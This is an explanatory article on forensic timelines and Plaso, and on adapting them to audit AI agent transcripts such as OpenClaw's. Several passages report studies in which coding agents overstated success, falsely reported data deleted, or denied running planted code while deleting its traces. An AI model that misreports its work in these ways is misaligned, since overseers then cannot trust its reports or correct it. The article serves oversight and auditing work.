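# Forensic super-timelines and security investigation views as models for reviewing what AI agents did

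## What a forensic timeline is and why it matters for reviewing AI agents

A forensic timeline is a chronological list of timestamped records from a computer. Investigators use it to work out what happened on the machine, usually after a break-in or a breach of company rules, and almost always without having seen the events themselves. The method dates from the late 1990s. Researchers have recently applied it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer. Because agents work with little supervision, someone has to check afterwards what they did.

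An invented case gives the idea. In SANS's *Artifact Timeline Creation and Analysis*, an exercise that the security-training institute put out in 2009, a company suspects an employee called Joe of reading two documents in the administrator's folder, deleting one of them and installing a program that wipes files. The investigator copies Joe's disk and merges the records that Windows keeps for its own purposes. Ten seconds of the afternoon of 4 August come out like this:

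| Time | Source | What the timestamp stands for |
|---|---|---|
| 15:19:20 | Joe's folder of recent documents | Creation of a shortcut to "Very secret document.txt" |
| 15:19:20 | File system | Last access to that document |
| 15:19:23 | UserAssist, in Joe's part of the Windows registry | Last start of Notepad from Joe's account |
| 15:19:23 | Joe's folder of recent documents | Creation of a shortcut to "Not to be seen document.txt" |
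| 15:19:23 | Notepad's Prefetch file | Last run of Notepad by any user |
| 15:19:26 | File system | Creation of Dc1.txt in the recycle bin of account 1004 |
| 15:19:29 | Index of the recycle bin | Deletion of "Not to be seen document.txt" |

No row settles the matter alone. The shortcuts tie both documents to Joe's account, but not to any program. UserAssist, where Windows counts the programs each user starts, has Joe running Notepad and nothing about which file he opened in it. Prefetch files exist to make programs start faster, and they cover the whole machine without naming a user. In the recycle bin the deleted document has a new name and sits in a folder that carries only an account number; the investigator needs yet another file, the Windows account database, to find that 1004 is Joe. Put the rows together and there is little room for doubt that Joe's account opened both documents and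 threw one away within seconds. Add the browser history, with a Google search for "how to delete files" at 15:17:43, and the case is stronger still. (Joe's account, at any rate. Nothing in the list establishes who sat at the keyboard.)

### Entries and events

The seven rows in Joe's table are timeline entries, in the terms used by Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves (2025) in *SoK*, a survey that tries to organize the field's vocabulary. An examiner makes timeline entries from artifacts, which are single units of interpretable data that can be extracted from a source, such as log lines and registry keys. Each entry has three parts, written (*t*, *S*, *C*), which are the three columns of the table. The timestamp *t* is converted to a common format. The source *S* should be as exact as possible, naming a particular registry key, for example, rather than just "the registry". The context *C*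 is what the timestamp stands for. The survey advises against calling the seven rows seven events. It defines an event as something that happened in the world, on whatever scale suits the question. Sending an email is an event, and so is each smaller step inside it, such as connecting to the mail server.

They keep the words apart because the meaning of a timestamp depends on how the software that wrote it works. An examiner has to know when the software updates a field called "modified" before treating its value as evidence of a modification. OSDFIR's *Pearls and pitfalls of timeline analysis* (2021), a post on a blog for open-source forensic tools, gives an example. Windows keeps a list of recent image files in one registry key, with one "last written" time for the whole key. A timeline tool may print a separate row for each item on the list and give every row that same time. In the example,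 an analyst who reads the rows as events concludes that somebody used the picture Schreckhorn.jpg on 7 April 2012, but Windows had only rewritten the list then, and the picture was last used several days earlier.

Breitinger and his co-authors write *E* for the event that occurred and *E*′ for the event that an examiner infers. The same entries may fit several inferred events, *E*′₁ to *E*′ₖ, and the examiner's work is largely to rule out the wrong ones. In Joe's case, the Prefetch file records five runs of Notepad on the machine, but UserAssist records only two from Joe's account. The exercise's conclusion, that other users ran it the other three times, is plausible, but the same numbers would result if Joe had also started Notepad in some way that UserAssist doesn't count. One event can also leave several entries. The recycle bin has two entries, three seconds apart, for the deletion, which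 was surely one act.

Practitioners generally do not follow this advice. Plaso, a prominent open-source program for building timelines, calls its entries events, and so do most of its users. Its documentation page *Scribbles about events* separates source-level events, which stay as close as possible to the data (a line in a log, the creation of a file), from system-level events that an analyst can derive from them and user-level events that an analyst can attribute to a person. For instance, a program's start and stop are two source-level events that combine into one execution. Plaso's developers thus draw much the same line as the survey between what the source holds and what somebody concludes from it, and they differ mostly in terminology. The survey's usage still seems safer, because "event" then always marks an inference, and a reader knows to ask what supports it.

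### From file times to super-timelines

The earliest of these tools handled only file system timestamps. The Coroner's Toolkit, which Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released in 1999, included a program called mactime that listed files in order of these timestamps. Unix stores three for each file: *mtime*, when its contents last changed; *atime*, when it was last accessed; and *ctime*, when its metadata, such as its owner or permissions, last changed.

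In *What Are MACtimes?* (2000), an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, Farmer describes a listing of file times from a Linux machine. The C compiler and its companion programs all have access times of about a quarter past midnight, as do two rarely used files that describe the format of the system's login records. The login records themselves contain nothing for that night. Farmer infers that somebody broke in and compiled a program to remove the traces of their presence. No entry records an intruder directly, so the inference depends on combining the side effects with the missing login record.

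In *Forensic discovery with MACtimes*, Farmer and Venema distinguish between learning when something happened by observing the activity directly and learning it from the activity's secondary effects on its surroundings. File times are secondary effects, and they are fragile. In one investigation, the listing had no access times because an administrator had copied every file for safekeeping, and copying a file reads it, which changes its access time.

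The weaknesses of file times were already familiar when *Mastering the Super Timeline With log2timeline* (Guðjónsson, 2010) argued for a broader timeline. Access times lose their value quickly, since an antivirus scan that opens every file resets them. Many systems no longer update them at all. Windows Vista and Windows 7 stopped doing so to gain speed, and a Linux administrator can turn the updates off with one option. A file system also typically keeps only the last occurrence of an event, so a program could run a thousand times and leave evidence of a single run, as Farmer noted in 2000. Because later activity overwrites earlier times, an investigator who arrives late will find fewer of the relevant ones.

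Guðjónsson also objected that a file-time listing leaves out events recorded inside files. A system log, for example, gets one row, and its modification time is nearly worthless because the operating system writes to the log constantly. The lines inside the log have their own timestamps and may hold what the investigator is looking for. Guðjónsson wanted a row for every line, along with rows from the registry, browser histories, document metadata and, where possible, devices the suspect could not reach, such as firewalls. Drawing on many sources also helps against tampering. Tools to falsify file times already existed, but an intruder who can alter one source may overlook another or have no access to it.

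A super-timeline is one chronological list that merges timestamps from file systems, logs, databases and application files. Guðjónsson mentions earlier attempts to build one with Zeitline, which had not been updated since 2006, and Ex-Tip, which its author had not maintained since its first release in May 2008. Most investigators used a separate script for each file format. Guðjónsson's log2timeline put the scripts into a common framework as parsers, modules that each read one format and turn its timestamps into timeline entries. When SANS announced the first version in 2009, it handled twelve formats. Rob Lee, who had taught timeline analysis at SANS since 2000, credited the tool with reviving timeline analysis.

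Guðjónsson admitted that there was little hard evidence that super-timelines beat the older approach. The only figure available came from a questionnaire about a different tool, CyberForensics TimeLab, whose test subjects solved a hypothetical case in 14 minutes, compared with 45 minutes using an established commercial product. Super-timelines also contained so many entries that the few that mattered were hard to find. Practitioners adopted the method anyway. Plaso, a Python engine, replaced log2timeline's original Perl program and builds super-timelines by default. Breitinger and his co-authors cite a 2024 survey in which 80.3% of practitioners used timelines "often" or "almost always".

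Security teams do related work with a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which gathers logs from many machines, raises alerts and supports investigation. The main difference is that a SIEM collects records from a whole organisation as they arise, whereas the classic super-timeline begins with the disk of one machine after something has gone wrong.

### An actor that writes its own account

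Everything so far assumes that the actor doesn't explain its actions. Intruders don't record their reasons, ordinary programs have none, and nobody asked Joe for his. The investigator therefore has to infer what happened from side effects alone.

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools until its task is done. Each action it requests, such as a shell command or web request, is a tool call, which includes the action's arguments. The software around the model normally keeps a transcript, which the AI company Anthropic defines for testing purposes as the complete record of a run, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The tool calls and their results come close to what Farmer and Venema meant by direct observation, since the software records them as they pass through. The reasoning and the closing summary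 are the model's own words, and a super-timeline of an ordinary computer has no counterpart to them.

*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) applies the usual forensic methods to OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant. Its central question is what the agent actually did, as opposed to what the user requested, knew or intended. Which of the older practices does an investigator still need when a good transcript might seem to answer that question, and which stop working when the actor is a language model that supplies its own commentary?

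A reviewer cannot rely on an agent's commentary alone. Anthropic's guidance gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may end its run by saying it has booked the flight, although the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies, describes an agent called Ash that reported a secret deleted after it had reset an email account, while the data remained directly recoverable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted the misleading claims that such agents make about their own work and classified 235 of them, or 69.3%, as overstated success. In one case the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about never received the work. Only the inferred event, delivery, was false,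 and the distinction between entry and event exists to prevent that confusion.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measured how much a reviewer loses by relying on an agent's reports. The same observer answered identical questions about the state of a task, once with only the user's instructions and the agent's reports, and once with the full recorded run. Over 37 tasks and 4,799 valid questions, the observer scored 40.7 points higher with the full record. This is a strong argument for reading transcripts, but it does not show whether a transcript is enough.

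Reviewing what an agent did requires a record the agent did not write. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) placed agents in workspaces where a planted file stood in for an ordinary code module, so an agent could run hostile code without meaning to. The planted code ran in 62 trials. Agents expressed awareness of some risk at some point in 46 of them, but only 13 final reports mentioned the problem. Three of those 13 denied that the code had run, although independent audits of the environment had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The final state of the disk was also unreliable, because some agents deleted or overwrote the marker file the planted code had left. The researchers could tell the cases apart only by matching the agents' commands against separate file-system logs. This procedure would have been familiar to a forensic investigator in 1999, and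 here it exposed false denials that a reader of the final reports would have believed.

The transcript's tool log and the agent's explanations also need to be kept apart. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, point out that a tool log can establish what an agent submitted and what came back, whereas an explanation establishes only what the agent said. When an explanation cites a source by a short label, the citation is of little use to an investigator unless the system also stored which record the label refers to. This stored link is called evidence binding. Traditional investigations rarely needed it because their subjects did not cite sources.

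Forensic examiners often test a hypothesis by repeating the suspected action on a clean machine and comparing the traces. This works less well for AI agents. Gruber and Hilgert tried it with OpenClaw, taking a disk image before and after each action, and found that the same request under the same conditions can leave different traces. When asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of standing instructions, but configuration files, credential stores and directory layouts were consistent across runs. Experiments can therefore still show what the surrounding software writes to disk when an agent takes a given action, but if a repeat run goes differently, that doesn't prove the original run differed from what the records suggest.

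## How log2timeline and Plaso build a super-timeline

Plaso builds a super-timeline with two programs. The first, log2timeline, reads the evidence and saves timeline entries in a storage file. The second, psort, sorts those entries and writes them out in a readable form. Guðjónsson's older Perl program, also called log2timeline, wrote its entries directly to one unsorted text file, which an investigator could search immediately. The developers acknowledge in a Plaso guide for users of the old version that this convenience is gone. But the storage file can hold information that a line of text did not, such as how the run was set up and which data the parsers failed to read. The current release, Plaso 20261027, dates from the end of October 2026.

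### From disk image to storage file

An investigation usually starts from a disk image, a file containing an exact copy of the suspect's disk. Users of the Perl program had to mount the image (attach it to their own computer as if it were a drive), then specify the suspect's time zone and choose a set of parsers. Plaso reads the image directly, and its developers strongly discourage mounting it.

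If the image has one ordinary partition, log2timeline needs no further input. According to Plaso's *Using log2timeline.py*, it stops for instructions when it finds several partitions, an encrypted partition, or Volume Shadow Copies, which are Windows snapshots of a drive's earlier states. One sample disk has a small partition and a large one encrypted with Microsoft's BitLocker, so the investigator has to choose a partition and supply a password or key.

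Snapshots can recover deleted files, but they are slow to process. Portland State University's *Plaso*, a set of course notes from 2026, estimates that each snapshot adds roughly one more run and recommends leaving snapshots out when they aren't needed. It is hard to know when they are needed. OSDFIR describes a case in which somebody had reinstalled the operating system after a break-in. Only a few of the timeline's roughly 20 million entries showed when the intruder had got in, and those came from a file system journal, a running list of changes to files, inside a snapshot. Plaso can also save time by reading only the paths an investigator lists, but the set of files for that kind of targeted collection did not include this journal.

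Before log2timeline goes through the files one by one, it collects general facts about the machine. Plaso's *Internals* lists the machine's name and time zone, its user accounts with their home folders, and the templates Windows uses to compose event-log messages. The account list lets Plaso match account numbers to names, which required a separate file in Joe's case. If the investigator hasn't specified which parsers to run, Plaso uses a preset list for the operating system it has recognised, or runs every parser if it has recognised none.

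Several worker processes then go through the files in parallel, including compressed logs and files inside .zip and .tar archives. A worker can compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change, and it looks for a parser that can read the file's format.

Plaso divides the work between parsers, which read a file format, and plugins, which interpret the data a particular program stores in that format. For example, Chrome and Firefox both store their history in SQLite databases. A single parser reads the database format, and a separate plugin for each browser finds the table of visits and interprets its timestamps. Plaso handles the Windows registry the same way, with plugins for individual keys.

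In a sample run on an image of a small, old Windows XP system, seven workers processed 18,675 sources in just under five minutes and produced 499,347 entries. Portland State gives a figure of 2 to 10 million entries for a full Windows image, with processing taking from 20 minutes to several hours.

### What an entry keeps

Each entry in the storage file consists of linked pieces. The first holds the time and what it stands for, which are the *t* and *C* of Breitinger and his co-authors. It refers to a second piece with the content, such as the text of a log line, and to the name of the parser that produced it. The content refers to the data stream it came from, usually a file, for which Plaso keeps the location and any hashes. Plaso therefore needs to store the description of a file with four timestamps only once.

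The location includes more than a file path. In a sample printout from Plaso's *Using pinfo.py*, one source appears as a chain that runs from an image file on the investigator's computer to a partition at a given offset in the image, then to the Linux file system in that partition, and finally to the folder /lost+found, which the file system identifies by inode number 11. Some parsers also store the byte offset of a record within its file, or the database query that retrieved it. Plaso's developers leave this to each parser for now, so an investigator can trace a row back to the right file, but only sometimes to the right place in it.

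When a parser recovers content from outside a file's regular structures, such as an old log record in unallocated space, Plaso marks it as "recovered". For certain types of data that have no time, Plaso creates a placeholder with the label "Not a time" and a timestamp of zero, which a computer reads as the first moment of 1970.

### Sorting, merging and exporting

By default psort writes out everything in the storage file in time order, in UTC, and merges duplicates, though an option turns the merging off. Plaso's manual gives several reasons why duplicates are so common. A file may have the same value for all its timestamps, a snapshot will contain most of the same log records as the live disk, or the same file may be stored in two places. In the manual's example, one row lists two paths for the installer package for Microsoft's Powertoys, evidently because psort combined two identical entries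 and kept both locations. In one sample run psort counted 23,157 duplicate removals among 143,960 stored entries. The same printout gives 143,812 entries as "included", so the removals can't have been subtracted from that figure.

While psort runs, it can also pass every entry to analysis plugins, which attach tags or write a report. One collects browser searches, and another looks up file hashes in VirusTotal, an online service that checks files for malware. The tagging plugin applies a list of rules. In the manual's example it attached 146 tags, 144 of them "Application Execution" and two "Document Printed". It attached a "Document Printed" tag to the Powertoys package because the package's "last printed" field contains a date in May 1999. The package is for Windows XP, which came out in 2001, so the date must be left over from an older template, and it is very doubtful that anyone printed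 anything. Because a tag is a conclusion drawn by a rule, an analyst should check it.

Plaso can export to a spreadsheet, a search database, JSON and other formats. Two of the older text formats, TLN and l2tcsv, show how much an export can lose. TLN has five fields separated by vertical bars. Harlan Carvey, a forensic investigator who wrote scripts for single file formats before log2timeline existed, described it in *timeline analysis pt iii* (2009) with a few rows from a Windows event log. The l2tcsv format was the default of the Perl log2timeline and has 17 fields. The table compares Plaso's *l2tcsv output format* with the source code of the Plaso module that writes TLN.

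| What the entry holds | 17-field l2tcsv | 5-field TLN |
|---|---|---|
| Time | date, time, timezone | Time, in seconds since 1970; repeated in Description |
| What the timestamp stands for | type, MACB (a four-letter code for file times) | inside Description |
| Kind of source | source ("LOG"), sourcetype ("Syslog") | Source, short label only |
| Machine and account | host, user | Host, User |
| Content | desc, short | inside Description |
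| Source file | filename, inode | absent |
| Parser | format | absent |
| Tags | notes | absent |
| Remaining details, such as a hash | extra | absent |
| Version of the row layout | version | absent |

Most of the fields that TLN drops are ones that let a reader check a row. A seven-field variant restores the time zone and, in most cases, the file name and inode. The TLN module also replaces every semicolon in the message with a space, because it uses semicolons to separate the parts of its Description field. Semicolons also separate commands on a command line, so the output for `make test; git push` no longer shows where the first command ended. According to the Forensics Wiki, the format leaves some cases undefined, including dates before 1970 and after January 2038, when a 32-bit count of seconds overflows.

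### One action, six rows

An invented example shows what these fields are for. On 3 March 2026 a user called Dana, working on a Linux server, types `sudo apt install nmap` to install a network scanner. The shell saves the command in Dana's history file, the package manager writes to its own log, and the file system stamps the new program file. From these three formats Plaso would make something like this:

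| Time (UTC) | What the timestamp stands for | Content | Source file | Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-11-20 08:41:00 | Last change to the file's contents | /usr/bin/nmap | /usr/bin/nmap | filestat |
| 2026-03-03 14:05:09 | Time of the command | sudo apt install nmap | /home/dana/.bash_history | text/bash_history |
| 2026-03-03 14:05:16 | Writing of the log line | install nmap | /var/log/dpkg.log | text/dpkg |
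| 2026-03-03 14:05:16 | Creation of the file | /usr/bin/nmap | /usr/bin/nmap | filestat |
| 2026-03-03 14:05:17 | Last change to the file's metadata | /usr/bin/nmap | /usr/bin/nmap | filestat |
| 2026-03-03 14:05:17 | Writing of the log line | status installed nmap | /var/log/dpkg.log | text/dpkg |

The row from 2025 is correct. The package manager keeps the modification time set by the package's makers, which can be months before the program was installed on this machine. An analyst who read the row as something that happened on the server would wrongly conclude that nmap was there in November. Limiting the timeline to 3 March would hide the row, which would do no harm in this case.

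To check the second row, an investigator follows its source column to /home/dana/.bash_history inside the disk image, extracts that file with another Plaso program, image_export, and looks for the command. If Plaso stored a hash during extraction, the investigator can also confirm that the file is the one Plaso read. The file's path is also the only link between the command and Dana's account, because the history file records the command and, if the user has enabled this, the time, but no user name. In a TLN export, the row would have "LOG" as its source, like the package manager's rows, and nothing to link it to Dana.

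### Formats that no parser reads

Plaso can extract only data that a contributor has written code to read. The release notes for May, Plaso (2026), show that coverage grows one product at a time, mostly through outside volunteers. The additions include Notes on the iPhone, call records from the messaging app Viber on Android, Discord messages, and server logs from the office software Confluence and Jira. Coverage can also shrink, as it did when the developers rewrote log2timeline in Python without carrying over all the old parsers.

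A super-timeline includes events from inside a file only if Plaso supports the file's format and the chosen preset enables the parser for it. If no parser recognises a file, its creation and modification times will normally still enter the timeline, because the filestat parser collects those for every file, but its contents will be missing and the timeline won't show that they are. Plaso stores a warning when a parser tries to read a record and fails, but not when no parser tries. On a phone with an unsupported chat app, the timeline therefore looks much the same whether the owner sent a thousand messages or none.

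Investigators can look for such gaps with pinfo, a small program that describes the storage file. It lists when and with what command the investigator ran log2timeline, which parsers were switched on, which sources they processed, how many entries each parser produced, and the warnings. The sample output includes two warnings from a system log, with the reason (an invalid month) and the file concerned. Portland State's notes recommend running pinfo before psort, and rightly caution that when a parser has no entries, either the disk has nothing of that kind or the parser went wrong. To find out which, somebody has to open the image and see whether the file is there.

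The pinfo tool can also compare two storage files, for instance from two runs on the same disk. In the sample comparison, one file has three entries and the other has 38. Most of the difference comes from system log lines that the smaller file lacks entirely, as would happen if a parser were missing. The comparison covers only counts, so pinfo reports two files with equal counts as "identical" even if their entries differ.

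### One timestamp, several rows

A timeline can also contain too many rows, like those that made Schreckhorn.jpg look newly opened. In the OSDFIR post, Plaso developer Joachim Metz describes the registry key behind that example, which has six values. Values *a* to *e* hold the names of recently used items, and MRUList (for "most recently used") holds their order. When every row gets the key's single time, 13:52:39, Lyskamm.jpg under *a* looks as recent as Schreckhorn.jpg under *b*.

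Windows most likely rewrote the list because someone had just used the item that MRUList puts first. The timestamp shows only that the other items were already in the list. In a real registry, this key lists programs that open .jpg files, not pictures, but lists of recent documents work in much the same way. Plaso's *Output and formatting* describes a single output field that holds all of a key's values together. This helps readers avoid mistaking the timestamp for the time each item was used, unless someone splits the field into separate lines for convenience.

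Merging can cause the opposite error. OSDFIR mentions a case where mactime combined three separate file activities into one because it had rounded their times to the second. A careful analyst has to check whether each row comes from one stored timestamp, several, or one that also produced other rows.

### What an agent's transcript would need

Agent programs commonly save their transcripts as JSON lines, a text format with one record per line and a name for each field. Plaso has a general parser for such files, but it needs a plugin for each product to identify which field is a time and which a tool call. The plugin for CloudTrail, the log of actions in an Amazon cloud account, extracts the action's name, user, source address and time, among other fields. A simpler plugin, for the logs of Docker containers (isolated environments in which a program runs), keeps only the container's identifier,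 the log line, the stream it came from and the time it was written.

The May 2026 release added no plugin for an agent product. Without a plugin, Plaso treats a transcript as it does the unsupported chat app. It adds the transcript's file times to the timeline but not the thousands of tool calls inside. If an agent runs in a Docker container and prints its activity to the console, that activity still reaches the timeline, because Docker logs each printed line. Each line appears as text that isn't split into fields, with Docker's time rather than the agent's.

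Writing the plugin takes little work. According to Plaso's *How to write a parser or (parser) plugin* and the Plaso template for JSON-lines plugins, the developer has to define the fields worth keeping, read them from each record, and supply a template for the message people will see. But every agent product names and nests its fields differently, so each needs its own plugin, and a product update that renames a field can silently break its plugin.

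Some of the choices in writing a plugin are harder than the code. If one record in a transcript contains two tool calls under a single timestamp, and the plugin prints a row for each, the two calls will appear to have run at the same moment. Metz's registry list has the same problem. The timestamp belongs to the record, and it may show when the software saved the model's request, but not when either command ran. A plugin can keep the calls in one row or label the time as that of the message. Records with no timestamp are worse. If Plaso gives them its placeholder, they all appear at the start of 1970, far from the messages they followed, even though their order was clear in the transcript.

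The general parser also limits lines to 64 × 1,024 characters, or about 65,000. That is enough for most logs, but a transcript record may contain an entire source file or a command's full output, and a record cut off at the limit is no longer valid JSON.

Each row also needs a pointer back to the original record. Plaso's ordinary pointer leads to the transcript file, and the stored hash identifies the copy Plaso read. A live transcript keeps growing as the agent works, so the hash will soon stop matching the file on the machine, and the investigator has to preserve the copy. A pointer to the file isn't enough if the file holds thousands of records and the agent ran the same test command forty times. The plugin should also store the line's position and any identifiers that the product assigns to the session and to each tool call, so that a reviewer can match a request with its result. These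 details would give a transcript row the evidence binding that Yun and colleagues found missing in agents' explanations, but only if the export keeps them. TLN has no field for the file or the position, so Plaso's JSON output, which includes the whole chain from image to file, is better for handing over a timeline that others can check.

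## What records an AI agent run leaves behind

A parser for agent transcripts is useful only if somebody knows which files to give it. Gruber and Hilgert identified these files for OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computer or a rented server and talk to through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. A central process called the gateway runs continuously, passing each message to the agent and running the tools the agent calls, from shell commands to a web browser. The agent can also delegate part of a task to a temporary subagent that works under its authority.

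### The OpenClaw study

Gruber and Hilgert installed version 2026.2.2-3 of the program on a Debian Linux virtual machine and read the source code to learn where it might store data. They took disk images before and after actions such as installing the program, setting it up and sending the agent requests. A script compared each pair of images and listed every file that had been added, removed or renamed, or whose contents or timestamps had changed. They filtered out the changes that Linux makes on its own, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed. This method ties each trace to a known cause, which an investigator in a real case doesn't have.

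They looked only at the disk, leaving out memory and network traffic, and they didn't test how long the records survive. Almost everything was in a hidden folder called .openclaw in the user's home directory. The main sources were these:

| Record | Location in .openclaw | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | `agents/{id}/sessions/*.jsonl` | Messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and their results |
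| Session index | `agents/{id}/sessions/sessions.json` | Names and identifiers of sessions, the model in use, the parent of a subagent |
| Scheduled-job records | `cron/jobs.json`, `cron/runs/` | Each job's schedule and task; times and outcomes of its runs |
| Subagent registry | `subagents/runs.json` | Task, start and end of each subagent |
| Memory files | `workspace/*.md`, `workspace/memory/`, `memory/` | Persona, facts about the user, daily notes, a search index |
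| Configuration backups | `openclaw.json.bak*` | Earlier settings, with the time of the last change |
| Runtime logs | `/tmp/openclaw/*.log`, outside the folder | Start and end of runs and tool calls, state of connections |

The transcripts are by far the richest of these records. A session is a long-lived conversation, and a run is one stretch of work within it, usually in response to a message. The index maps each session's readable name to the identifier used as the transcript's file name. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but only renames the transcript, adding "deleted" and the time, so an investigator who looks beyond the index can still read the contents.

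Gruber and Hilgert sort the artifacts into five groups. *Reasoning and cognition* holds the agent's recorded reasoning. *Identity and configuration* covers what the agent is and could do, such as its settings, persona and permissions. *Knowledge and recall* holds what it has accumulated while running. *Communication* shows who exchanged what with the agent, and through which channel. *Actions and effects* contains the tool calls, scheduled jobs and subagents. A transcript belongs to several groups.

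To test the scheme, they applied it to published lists of artifacts from two other systems, the ChatGPT mobile app and AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents. Every artifact fitted, but this is weak support because groups this broad would accommodate almost any file. The two groups that stayed empty for AutoGen are more informative. Its investigators had reported neither reasoning nor structured records of actions, partly because AutoGen's developers had abandoned its runtime logging, and partly because the investigators used traditional methods for disks, memory and networks and did not treat reasoning or action records as kinds of evidence. An investigator using the five groups as a checklist would have noticed that two were empty and asked why.

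### Following one action through the records

Suppose that Dana asks OpenClaw over Telegram to run the tests for a web shop and for its payment service. The model answers with one message that contains two tool calls, both to the tool that runs shell commands. The first call has the identifier call_a and the second call_b. The payment tests finish sooner, so their result, a failure, comes first in the transcript. A reader who paired calls with results by position would blame the web shop. The identifiers prevent this:

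1. The investigator finds the first call in the model's message and notes the tool, the exact command and the identifier, call_a.
2. Among the later records of the type "toolResult", the investigator looks for the one whose toolCallId is also call_a. It contains the output, an error flag and a time, and for a shell command sometimes the exit code and duration.
3. The investigator searches the runtime logs for call_a. The entries for the tool's start and end also contain the identifier of the run, which ties the call to one piece of work.

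Doing the same for call_b puts the failure in the right place. These identifiers can also establish the order of events when clocks are out of sync. If a call is in the logs but missing from the transcript, somebody may have edited the transcript.

A subagent's transcript can mislead an investigator about who wrote an instruction, because the task the subagent received appears as a message from "user" although no person wrote it. If the transcript contains a "user" instruction to delete old backups, for example, the investigator can take the session identifier from the top of the transcript and look it up in the session index, where the field spawnedBy may name the parent session. The parent's transcript should contain a call to the tool sessions_spawn with the same identifier and the text of the task. If that text matches the "user" message, the parent agent wrote the instruction. The investigator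 can then read backward from the call to the last message from a person. If that message came through Telegram, its header gives the sender's name, account number and time. If a cleanup has removed the index entry, the subagent's transcript often stays on disk, and the parent's call still identifies it.

A scheduled job may run in the main session or in a separate one, so a reader of the main transcript can miss it. The job's run history includes these separate runs and helps identify actions that no user message preceded. Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action as directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. Whether the deleted backups belong in the second class or the third depends on what Dana asked for, which can't be determined by matching identifiers.

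A transcript also doesn't establish what Dana knew, because it contains reasoning and tool details that the user may never have seen. With some model providers, OpenClaw forwards only the text the model has marked as its final answer. With others, it doesn't enforce this filter. An investigator has to work out separately what the user could see before concluding that they were aware of anything in the transcript.

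### What the transcript leaves out

A model's context is everything it receives before it produces its next step, including standing instructions, tool descriptions, memory files and the conversation so far. The version of OpenClaw in the study assembled this context afresh and did not store it. A reviewer can therefore only estimate whether the context included a warning when the model made a bad decision.

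An investigator can partly reconstruct what the model had to work with during a run. The newest configuration backup from before the incident gives the likely settings. The transcript contains the text that the agent read, wrote or edited with its file tools, so the investigator can roughly reconstruct the memory files, but not changes the user made in an ordinary text editor. The runtime logs sometimes list the tools available to the model but don't name the session, so the investigator has to assign each list to the run that started just before it. In long sessions, the transcript also marks where the software replaced earlier conversation with a summary. The model could not read the original text after that point, but the reviewer still can, and could easily fault the agent for ignoring something it no longer had.

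The other gap in the record is the model's reasoning. OpenClaw saves whatever the provider sends back, and the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini send a summary plus an encrypted version that the investigator can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful. They also warn, citing research by Anthropic and others, that even visible reasoning often omits what shaped an answer. It seems best to treat a summary as a lead and check it against the tool calls.

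Other agents' records have the same gaps. Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026) introduces a viewer for the local files of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Those files lack some of the exact requests to the provider, system instructions and retry identifiers, and the viewer cannot reproduce hidden reasoning.

OpenClaw's developers have since closed much of the first gap. According to the current *Trajectory bundles* documentation, OpenClaw now records the compiled context, the submitted prompt and every tool call by default. An owner can export these as a bundle, along with the tool descriptions the model received. If a tool is still running or its outcome is unknown, the record has no success field, so readers won't mistake a missing result for a success. But each session's capture is limited to 10 MiB, and when it is full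 the program drops the oldest material. A long run can therefore lose its beginning, where a harmful instruction may have entered. The program also truncates very long texts, and a crash can lose entries it has not yet saved.

### How long the records last

In the version that Gruber and Hilgert examined, OpenClaw deleted runtime log files older than 24 hours when its logger started or someone changed the logger's settings. An administrator who restarted the assistant to diagnose a problem would have triggered the deletion. The log files have since moved out of /tmp, but OpenClaw still removes them after 24 hours. OpenClaw's *Store maintenance and retention* gives most of the other current defaults, and the registry figure comes from Gruber and Hilgert's study.

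| Record | Default retention |
|---|---|
| Runtime logs | 24 hours |
| Entries in the subagent registry | About an hour at most |
| Separate sessions of scheduled jobs | 24 hours |
| Run history of scheduled jobs | 7 days, and the newest 2,000 rows per job |
| Captured context and prompts | 14 days, and 512 MiB in total |
| Inactive conversations | Archived after 30 days |
| Archived copies of deleted transcripts | No age limit, but subject to a 10 GB disk budget |

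By default, OpenClaw may delete the sessions of scheduled jobs and subagents at an age when it would only archive a chat with a person. This suits a user who wants a tidy list of chats but not a reviewer, because those sessions record work that nobody was watching. Archived copies of their transcripts may survive. A user can also lengthen the retention limits, but this helps only if they do it before the incident.

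Storage formats change quickly too. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, each agent's session index and transcripts are stored in one SQLite database, and the JSON files from the study are left over from older versions. Hermes Agent, a similar assistant, has also replaced its per-session files with a database, according to Nous Research's *Session Storage*. Gruber and Hilgert published their file locations in a machine-readable format for forensic tools, but part of that list was out of date within months. A Plaso plugin for the old files would find little on a new installation. It might find a lot on an upgraded machine, because OpenClaw keeps the original files in an archive folder until somebody deletes them.

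According to OpenClaw's *Logging*, the program masks passwords and keys before it saves log lines and transcript messages. A saved command can therefore differ from the one that ran. OpenClaw keeps the first six and last four characters of any secret with 18 or more. The masking protects the user, and the ten remaining characters will often be enough to recognise a known key.

### Access and the order of collection

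*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a general process model for such investigations, organized by what the investigator can access. A white-box investigator has the AI model itself, including its weights (the numbers that training produced) and its training data. A grey-box investigator has the logs, prompts, tool-call records and settings of a deployed system, but not the AI model. A black-box investigator has only inputs, outputs and their timing. The process model describes what each investigator can do in the collection, preservation, analysis and reporting phases. The paper places the OpenClaw study in the grey-box category, as a detailed account of one kind of system.

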